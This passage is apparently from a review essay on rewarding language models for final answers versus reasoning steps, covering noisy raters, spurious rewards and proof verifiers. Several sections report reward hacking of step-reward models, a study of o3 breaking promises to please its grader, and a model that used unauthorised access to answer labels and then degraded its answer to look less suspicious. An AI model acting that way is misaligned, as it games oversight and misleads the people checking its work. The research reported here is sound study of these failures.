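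Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a rater who makes random mistakes. GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group, σ, so the gap becomes d/σ, where d is the discrimination. If w is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly and η is the learning rate, then in the simplest case

rate of change of w = −η × (d/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

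Everything on the right except the discrimination, d, is positive, so the sign of d determines the direction of training. If d is at all positive, the model slowly improves. If d is zero, the model drifts, and if d is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with a set of tests, then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

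| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The last row shows that it takes little to ruin a model, although part of the collapse may come from responses that exceeded the length limit and scored zero.

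The two rows with a discrimination of 0.3 are relevant to raters who see only final answers, because these raters may reject most answers to problems they can't solve. The model learned more from the strict rater than from the lenient one, and the formula may explain this. When a model is right about 13% of the time, the strict rater gives few rewards, so σ is small and d/σ is about 1.6, compared with about 0.7 for the lenient rater. For a model that is right 87% of the time, the two figures would swap. Strict rating should therefore do less harm early in training, or on hard problems, than it does once the model is usually right.

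### How many ratings it takes to see the gap

A small gap is also hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a developer collects n independent verdicts on correct outputs and n on wrong ones. If h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the measured gap has a standard error of

√((h(1 − h) + f(1 − f))/n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs it to be about 2.8 standard errors wide. Solving for n gives

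n ≈ 7.8 × (h(1 − h) + f(1 − f))/d²

The term in brackets varies little between raters unless their rates are extreme, so the number of ratings grows roughly with 1/d².

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, high-school graduates had a discrimination of 0.06 with bare answers and 0.21 with reasoning traces. With their hit and false-alarm rates, the formula gives about 990 verdicts of each kind for bare answers, nearly 13 times the figure of about 77 for traces. The squared ratio of the two gaps between hit and false-alarm rates accounts for a factor of 11 to 12. The rest arises because the bare-answer group's acceptance rates were closer to 50%, where verdicts vary most.

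These multiples are only as reliable as the two estimates used to calculate them. The 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.07. If the true figure were 0.13, bare answers would need less than three times as many ratings as traces, and if it were zero, no number of ratings would be enough.

Rad and colleagues' equation implies a smaller penalty, since halving the discrimination d only doubles the training time. But the equation describes average training and omits the random variation in individual verdicts. After n verdicts, the useful movement is proportional to n × d and the random movement to √n, so the useful movement becomes larger only after a number of verdicts proportional to 1/d². For the two groups of graduates, the equation predicts training that is about 3.4 times slower, while including random variation gives the factor of 11 to 13. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how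 many verdicts go into each update.

### Mistakes that more raters don't fix

A developer with enough money can buy 13 times as many ratings. Whether they help depends on whether the raters make different mistakes.

If each rater independently has a 60% chance of judging an output correctly, a majority of 25 raters will be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If the output is misleading and each rater has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to about 15% and 2%. Adding raters makes the panel's verdict more predictable in both cases, but it also makes the verdict more likely to be wrong when the output is misleading.

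Raters can also share part of their error without all being misled. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of m raters is worth

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli's nine model judges, which were worth about two votes, would have a ρ of about 0.44 under this formula. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth 2.3 votes.

Hiding the reasoning plausibly increases the part of the error that raters share. Raters who work through an argument may make mistakes at different steps. But if they can't solve the problem and see only a number, they can judge little except whether it looks right, and people with similar schooling tend to agree about that.

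### Rewarding the expected answer

If raters accept answers because they seem plausible, training rewards the answers they expect. For example, ignoring leap years, a room needs 366 people to guarantee that two share a birthday, but only 23 to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Most people find 23 far too low, while 183, about half of 365, looks sensible.

Suppose hurried raters work out neither problem and instead accept 80% of answers that look right and 30% of those that look odd. At first, the model gets each question right half the time. In a simple version of the update rule, each round of training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e raised to the power of the reward gap.

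| | Certain to share | More likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 366, accepted 80% of the time | 23, accepted 30% of the time |
| Model's wrong answer | 730, accepted 30% of the time | 183, accepted 80% of the time |
| Reward gap | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model right before training | 50% | 50% |
| Model right after four rounds | 88% | 12% |

Averaged over both problems, the raters' discrimination is zero and the model's accuracy stays at 50%. But training has changed the model a great deal. On the second problem, the model used to give the correct answer half the time and now almost never does. Hiring more raters would give more precise estimates of the 80% and the 30% but would not close the gaps.

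A positive average doesn't prevent this. If three quarters of the problems resembled the first, average discrimination would be 0.25, and long training would take the model from 50% accuracy towards 75%. The developer would see steady progress while the model came to get every problem of the second kind wrong. Rad and colleagues' result about the sign of d therefore has to hold for each problem separately.

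In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half. The number 23 can look absurdly low, but a rater has a reason to accept it after reading that 23 people form 253 pairs, any of which might match. A rater in a hurry might also accept the wrong answer, 183, if the explanation were that half of 365 is about 183.

Real raters sometimes produce negative gaps, as Kim and colleagues' participants did on factual questions that most people get wrong. Model judges can also perform worst where a correct answer is hardest to recognise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, includes one such result from Zhou and colleagues. Without a reference answer, their judge rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

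Reversed rewards seem more likely to do lasting damage when the affected problems have something in common. Lv and colleagues, also in the survey, reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. The reversed questions followed no pattern, so the model had no rule to learn from them. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

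Zhu and Kang tested errors that do follow a pattern by replacing correct answers in the answer key with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as they replaced more of the key, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. The 9.8-point loss is smaller than one would expect from the birthday example, partly because about a sixth of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

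*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined naturally occurring errors in programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. Training did not increase the share of such programs in any of three model families, as one would expect when tests pass correct programs more often than wrong ones. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a few tasks, and the averages hid this.

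### Letting the model vote on its own answers

Some researchers have trained models without raters or answer keys. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every output that matches it earns a reward of 1. This rewards the model almost purely for giving the expected answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the test questions themselves, but without their answers. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

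On AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, an output with a different wrong answer doesn't match it and correctly gets a reward of zero. This happened most of the time because the model's answers were so scattered.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model is right 12.9% of the time, giving every output a reward of zero would be correct about 87% of the time. And whenever the majority label is wrong, the hit rate on that question is zero because no correct output can match the label. Some wrong outputs do match it, so the gap on that question is negative.

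That makes the improvement puzzling. Part of the explanation is that what a model learns on questions where its majority answer is right can change its majority answer on others, whereas the problems in the birthday example are separate. Zuo and colleagues repeated the vote throughout training, and one model's average score ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote score.

If a model usually gives the wrong answer, taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case of two possible answers. If the model gives the right one with probability q, the chance that the majority of m samples differs from the answer the model is more likely to give is at most e^(−2m(q − 1/2)²). With 257 samples, the majority label is wrong at most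 0.6% of the time when q = 0.6, and at least 99.4% of the time when q = 0.4. A developer generally can't detect the second case without outside information, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a right one.

Gupta and Joshi describe longer runs by He and colleagues in which every reward that a model generated for itself eventually led to collapse on large training sets. In one majority-vote run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. The same survey includes results from Lin and colleagues that closely resemble the birthday example. Across three models, voting lost 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%, although the share of correct first attempts held steady or rose.

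### Gains from rewards with no information

Higher test scores after training don't show that the verdicts were accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| An output earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| It matched the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| It matched the original model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
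| It matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss came up heads | 21.4 points |
| It put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

A coin toss is equally likely to reward right and wrong answers, so it can't have taught the model which answers were right. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to *clipping*, a limit in GRPO on how far one update may change the probability of an output. They found that clipping can strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit was writing Python code in the middle of a solution, without running it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%.

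More frequent use of code can't be the whole explanation. If nothing else had changed, writing code in 90% of answers instead of 65% would have raised the score to about 58%, and writing it every time would have raised it to 61%. With random rewards, the score reached about 71%.

Memorization may account for some of the rest. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems the model couldn't have seen in training, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, which can shift the baseline score used to measure the gain.

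Memorization doesn't explain all the gains either, since some appear on other models and on clean problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two versions gave sharply different results, even though the rewards were equally uninformative. The model's existing knowledge and what the prompt brought out mattered more than the reward.

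The gains also depended on the model and the test. Random and wrong rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

This casts some doubt on the majority-vote results too. When Shao and colleagues repeated Zuo and colleagues' method, it worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. Zuo and colleagues had reported that it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, so the two teams disagree about how widely the method works. Zuo and colleagues' main result, on AIME 2024, comes from a model and a benchmark for which memorisation is a known concern.

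A developer who trains a model on raters' verdicts about bare answers and sees its scores rise should repeat the training with verdicts chosen by coin toss. The two results should be compared on problems newer than the model, and preferably for more than one family of models. The difference between them is what the raters contributed.

### When the judge never sees the reasoning

In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, published by the Indian company Gnani.AI, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the verdicts of another model, which compared pairs of responses for helpfulness. The judging model saw the full responses, not just bare answers, but it never saw the hidden reasoning that came before them, so that reasoning had no direct effect on the verdict.

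The length of the reasoning drifted during training, and the team tried to control it with a bonus for the shortest trace. Mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, but the judge's score still improved.

Hiding the reasoning would not have caused this without the bonus. But a judge that could see the reasoning might have marked the model down for having none, while this one could notice only if the responses got worse. Either they didn't get worse on these open-ended prompts, or the judge missed it. A milder version of the bonus, which rewarded traces near a target length, still shortened the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score by more than 25 points on AIME, where reasoning clearly matters. The team finally penalised only traces above a generous length limit.

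Training on the judge's verdicts brought gains, including 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 5.8 on the hardest GPQA questions. It also made the model worse at things the judge didn't reward. On tasks that ask for a short phrase from a text, scores fell by 24 to 38 points, mostly because the model started wrapping the phrase in a sentence. In translation into English, the share of outputs in the right script dropped from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source instead of translating it. Hiding the reasoning doesn't obviously explain either loss, since both are visible in the responses.

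### Learning to side with the grader

Besides drifting towards whatever earns reward, a capable model may form a view of what its grader wants and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by further training two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, the model's beliefs about its grader are affecting what it does.

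The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise to complete a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
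|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions also followed the grader's supposed coding-style preferences more than earlier versions did, while their responses to conflicts between other parties changed little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. All the versions were unreleased and came from one model, so the result shows that such training can have this effect but doesn't show how common it is.

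The finding makes the birthday problem look worse, although nobody in these experiments was rating bare answers. A model that merely drifts towards 183 has lost the right answer, 23, but one that tracks its grader could retain it and still give 183 because it predicts that the rater will prefer 183. Wen and colleagues' finding that human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing doesn't require the model to have retained the right answer.

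In at least one reported case, a model deliberately submitted a worse answer to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task and then degraded its solution on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

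## Supervising outcomes or supervising steps

Outcome supervision works well when there is an easy and reliable way to check whether a result is right. A program with an answer key rejects 1/6 in the ball problem every time, however convincing the solution is. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) recommends outcome feedback where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and feedback on the steps where there is none.

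A developer goes against this advice by hiding the reasoning from raters who have no answer key or test. The raters still judge only the answer, but they can't check it, so their labels are only as good as their own attempts at the problem. They also can't use the recommended alternative of marking the steps, because the steps are hidden.

### What an outcome reward model reads

Like the outcome reward model in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, Uesato and colleagues' model took full solutions as input, but its labels came only from the final answers. After every line, it estimated the chance that the final answer would match the key. Their process reward model, also after every line, estimated whether every step so far was right. They trained it on solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

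The outcome model was also checking steps, although it was trained on answer labels. On solutions that people had marked step by step, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

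Hiding the reasoning from raters therefore doesn't require hiding it from the reward model. A developer could show raters only the final answers, so that the AI's arguments can't sway them, and train a reward model to predict their verdicts from the full solutions. The reward model might learn to check steps if the verdicts were accurate, as it did in this experiment, but if raters accepted whatever looked right, it would learn to recognise steps that lead to answers that look right. The labels in this experiment came from an answer key, so its success is weak evidence of what would happen with unreliable raters.

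### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. In the outcome version, a 70-billion-parameter language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it over several rounds on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, which requires a full worked solution for each problem instead of the single number the outcome version needs.

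At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. The researchers counted wrong final answers. For each model, they also had people look for wrong steps in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Training | Method of choosing the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
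| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Solutions that an outcome reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of training led to almost the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained only on right answers made far more mistakes in the steps leading to them. The people who marked the steps often disagreed, but the gap has the same direction however their disagreements are counted. If a step counts as wrong only when both readers objected, the first two rows become 7.9% and 4.8%, and if one objection is enough, they become 31.7% and 18.0%.

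Some of these mistakes were harmless. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, one model correctly answered 12 but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The arithmetic was right, but a program that checks only the final answer can't detect that the sentence makes no sense.

In the last row, the model learned from a reward model that took the model's reasoning steps as input but was trained only on labels for final answers. This removed most of the extra reasoning errors. Accurate answer labels therefore gave much of the benefit of process supervision, as long as the reward model also received the reasoning.

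In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, with far more human feedback. They collected 800,000 step labels on about 75,000 solutions, while Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 marked solutions. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, and lowering one step to 0.30 reduces the score to 0.25.

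The process model chose correctly 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote and clearly worse than the process model. On 234 questions from newer exams, the process model got 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so either the type of label or the choice of data could explain the difference between them. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process model replaced the human labelers. They labeled the same solutions in three ways: with the large model's mark for each step, with its single verdict on the whole solution, and with a single verdict from the answer key. The step marks produced the best small reward model, and the answer key produced the worst.

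More surprisingly, single verdicts from a large model that read the argument worked better as labels than single verdicts from the answer key, even though the researchers graded the small models only on whether they picked solutions with right final answers. Their explanation is that solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning also match the key, which teaches the reward model to accept such reasoning. The large model was an unusually good judge, however, because it had learned from people who knew the correct answers.

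Lightman and colleagues think the amount of feedback explains why they found that step labels gave a clear advantage in final answers and the earlier study didn't. In their data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels did better as the number of labels grew. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Step rewards later ran into trouble in that kind of training.

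### How much harder it is to learn from outcomes

A label for each step carries more information than one label for the whole solution, so learning from outcomes should take more data. A theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* limits how much more. It applies to a fixed collection of n recorded solutions with H steps each. Every step has a true reward, but the learner gets only the steps and each solution's total reward. It then fits step rewards whose sums are as close as possible to the recorded totals.

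Scores for whole solutions can show how much a single step matters when the solutions differ only in that step. Suppose a solution has two steps, each done carefully or carelessly. Two careful steps earn 1.0, a careless first step with a careful second earns 0.5, and a careful first step with a careless second earns 0.9. Carelessness therefore lowers the score by 0.5 in the first step and by 0.1 in the second.

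The theorem bounds the error in predicting how much reward some new model would earn on average:

error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ)/n)

Here K is the number of reward functions under consideration, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C measures coverage. Halving the error takes four times as many solutions, and doubling the length of the solutions takes at most eight times as many. The paper's "polynomial factors" are factors like this last one, which grow as a fixed power of the length. The data needed to learn from step labels is also proportional to C, so outcome labels are no harder to learn from, apart from the factors of H.

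C is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, between how often the new model takes a step in a situation and how often that step appears there in the recorded solutions. If the new model relies on a step that never appears in the records, C is infinite and the theorem is useless. But C can be small even if the records contain no whole solutions like the new model's. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and each choice in the recorded solutions was random. A new model that always takes the first option follows a route that appears about once in a million records, but each of its choices appears in half of them, so C is only 2.

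That example assumes the situation at step 20 does not depend on the earlier steps. For a language model, the situation includes all the text so far, so only records with the same 19 earlier choices count, and C is back to about a million. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* acknowledges that its coverage condition essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions when a language model writes one token at a time. Outcome labels may still be no worse than step labels here, but the bound is too weak to offer much reassurance about either.

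The result also applies to previously collected data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own data as they go. It presents a method that learns from outcomes with a polynomial amount of data under a related coverage condition. But in the worst case, learning from outcomes can take far more data than learning from steps. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which the data needed grows exponentially with d, the number of quantities that determine the reward. With a reward after each step, it grows roughly as d².

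None of this helps a developer whose outcome labels are wrong. The theorem assumes each recorded total is the true reward, and Chen and colleagues allow random noise only if the outcome is right on average. In the birthday example, a reward model trained on the raters' verdicts would converge on 0.8 for the wrong answer, 183, and 0.3 for the right one, 23. More data would bring it closer to those figures, and the guarantee would then cover how well it predicts the raters' verdicts rather than how well it identifies correct answers.

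The same dependence affects a popular way to label steps without people. The model finishes a partial solution many times, and a program counts how many of the endings are right. In the ball problem, perhaps 40% of the attempts that start just before the miscount reach 1/3, but only 5% of those that start just after it do. This change in the success rate is called the step's *advantage*, and the 35-point drop locates the error. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that rewarding advantages leads to the same best model as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the raw success rates can lead to a worse one. But the program can't count the right endings without the correct answer, so this method doesn't work where nobody can check the answer.

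### Right answers with unsound reasoning

Even an accurate answer key leaves out a lot about how a model reached its answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with rewards based on their final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience read and annotated these alongside official solutions, and different people reviewed each annotation in three rounds. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

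| Source of the problems | Number | Right answer | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning collection | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% |

Of the 117 right answers, 59 lacked sound reasoning. For instance, the models often guessed a general pattern from a few cases, which is a good way to find an answer but doesn't prove it. On the hardest problems, none of the models' 13 right answers had sound reasoning behind it.

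These counts show how well the answer key works as a test of reasoning. All 58 sound solutions pass, a hit rate of 100%, but so do 59 of the 88 unsound ones, a false-alarm rate of 67%. The key's discrimination between sound and unsound reasoning is therefore only 0.33, even though it is always correct about the answers.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who needs only the number loses nothing if the model guessed it correctly. But when the same model has to write a proof or tackle a problem without a known answer, a good guess is no longer as useful as a sound argument. Guo and colleagues blame training on outcomes, but they tested no model that had been trained differently, so their figures can't establish the cause. Uesato and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of the cause, though the gap it found was much smaller and the problems were much easier.

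The paper also warns that flawed solutions are spreading into training data, and reports that 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws. But its table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers in that collection that have sound reasoning. Unless the warning refers to a different sample, the figure seems to be mislabeled in one of the two places.

### Accepting only answers with an approved argument

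People can also use step checking to decide which answers to trust. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites a model's answer as a chain of small steps. Each step has to cite a source, a calculation or something given in the problem. Model judges examine the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

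In each of three separate runs of the main test, Qwen3-14B answered 100 GPQA science questions and judged the answers, with a second model rewriting them. Its first answers were right 56.3% of the time. The system certified 105 of the 300 attempts (35%), and 92 of those answers (87.6%) matched the key. It certified 51 of the answers only after adding an assumption of its own, such as a choice of units, and 40 of these were right. Of the 54 it certified without an added assumption, 52 were right.

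The researchers then gave the certified chains, which had already passed one set of judges, to outside model auditors that didn't have the key. The auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of the chains, depending on how the researchers combined the audits. Right answers were again more common than approved arguments.

Some of the auditors' objections may have been unjustified. The auditors saw shortened versions of the chains, so they may have mistaken missing context for a gap in the reasoning, and no person or proof checker settled who was right. But the auditor that read all 105 chains was more likely to accept those with right answers. It rejected 34 chains, including 25 with right answers, so it accepted 67 of the 92 chains with right answers and only 4 of the 13 with wrong ones, a discrimination of about 0.42. That estimate is rough because there were so few wrong answers and the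 105 chains came from only 47 questions.

Checking steps also took a lot of compute, and a majority vote did nearly as well. With the same amount of generated text, the model could answer each question eight times. Accepting only answers with strong agreement covered the same 35% of questions and was right on 82.9% of them. Step checking scored 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better. With 30 answers per question, which took about 1.6 times as much total compute as the step checker, voting covered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of them.

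Refusals to certify often had nothing to do with the quality of the argument. In a separate run on 100 problems, 88 finished without crashing. Of those, 52 ended because the system failed to write a valid chain, so no judge saw one. Using such refusals as a training signal would partly reward answers that are easy to reformat.

### The case against rewarding steps

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, the best-known argument for not supervising steps. The paper describes R1-Zero, a model that learned mathematics and programming from automatic checks. R1-Zero earned one reward if its answer matched the key or its program passed the tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the 500 MATH problems where Lightman and colleagues' process reward model had reached 78.2%, R1-Zero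 got 95.9%. The underlying models were very different, so these scores aren't a fair comparison of the two kinds of feedback, but they do show that strong mathematical performance doesn't require step labels.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for avoiding process reward models. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training will learn to exploit a learned reward model. The reward model then has to be retrained, which takes a lot of compute.

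The earlier experiments support the second reason. Lightman and colleagues collected nearly 1.1 million step labels and kept 800,000. They accepted labelers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions, which leaves room for considerable error. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labels because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous. Even these labelers had the correct final answers to help them.

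Later work gives many examples of exploitation:

- *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training setup that, by accident, penalised solutions with more steps. The model learned to write a single enormous step, which defeats the purpose of judging step by step.
- In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model that trained on a reward model built from human step labels ended up writing empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. With a reward model built without such labels, this took much longer to go wrong, and the model eventually wrote one step and stopped.
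- *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) tracked an AI agent's step rewards alongside its real success rate. The step rewards kept rising, while the success rate peaked and then fell.

*Stop Summation* recommends adding rewards from a real answer check to the step rewards, but a run that combined the two, with the step rewards doubled, still collapsed after 365 updates.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that outcome reward models resist this kind of gaming best because they rest on verified answers. *DeepSeek-R1* is more cautious and rejects learned reward models of both kinds for reasoning tasks. In both positions, the protection comes from the answer key. An outcome reward model trained on raters' guesses about final answers alone has no answer key behind it, so there is little reason to expect it to be hard to exploit.

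Rewarding visible steps may also make a model less candid about its reasoning. The model can earn the reward by reasoning better or by leaving out whatever a rater would mark down, such as a guess or a doubt. If it guesses 1/3 in the ball problem and then writes a tidy counting argument for that answer, a rater sees only the argument. Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues tested whether step rewards have this effect, so their results don't show how large the risk is.

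DeepSeek seems to have had a related worry. When it trained the full R1 model on general questions, it scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to minimise interference with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content could appear anywhere. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

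Uesato and colleagues make a safety argument for supervising steps. Training an assistant on users' overall satisfaction rewards it for steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later change in their preferences can't increase the reward for an earlier action, so training doesn't favour actions that cause such a change. This is a good argument about influence over time, but it applies less to persuasion within a single rating, because the step the rater is judging is also the text that may mislead them.

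### A return to judging arguments

Rewarding final answers can't train a model to write proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. DeepSeek therefore went back to a learned judge in November 2025, ten months after R1. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and declared obviously flawed ones correct.

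They first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof without any reference solution, lists its problems and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and the verifier's reward was one minus the distance between its score and theirs.

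This reward is itself a form of outcome supervision, so the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score while citing problems that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the score. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model also measured this quality, so part of that rise may only mean that the verifier had learned what its checker accepts.

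*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in judges of ordinary chatbot responses. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters that named a product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both preferred the same response as the human expert. O3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including that the other response was too long and left out the product's name. O3-mini gave none of them and praised the emoji instead.

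When the researchers trained a judge on verdicts alone, the overlap between its reasons and the experts' declined. Rewarding the judge only when both the verdict and the reasons were right raised the overlap from 25% to 37%. It also raised the accuracy of the verdicts by 3 and 7 points on two benchmarks. The overlap measure is somewhat harsh, since a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the expert didn't mention. But the accuracy gains suggest that the reasons contained information that the verdicts didn't.

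DeepSeek used a verifier to train a model to write proofs and grade its own work. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the model's self-assessment makes up the other 24%.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
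| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof gets a higher reward for saying so than for claiming a flawed proof is correct. But a flawed proof that the verifier accepts also belongs in the top row and gets the full reward, so the verifier has to keep up with the writer. The team retrained the verifier on new proofs as the writer improved. They labeled these proofs by running the verifier on each one many times and using the second model to confirm any problems it found. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

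For the hardest problems, the system kept revising a proof until it passed 64 checks. These offer less protection than 64 independent checks would, because the same model wrote and verified the proofs, and a mistake it can't recognise will pass every check. Human evaluation is therefore important. Mathematicians who read the best proofs credited the model with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant.

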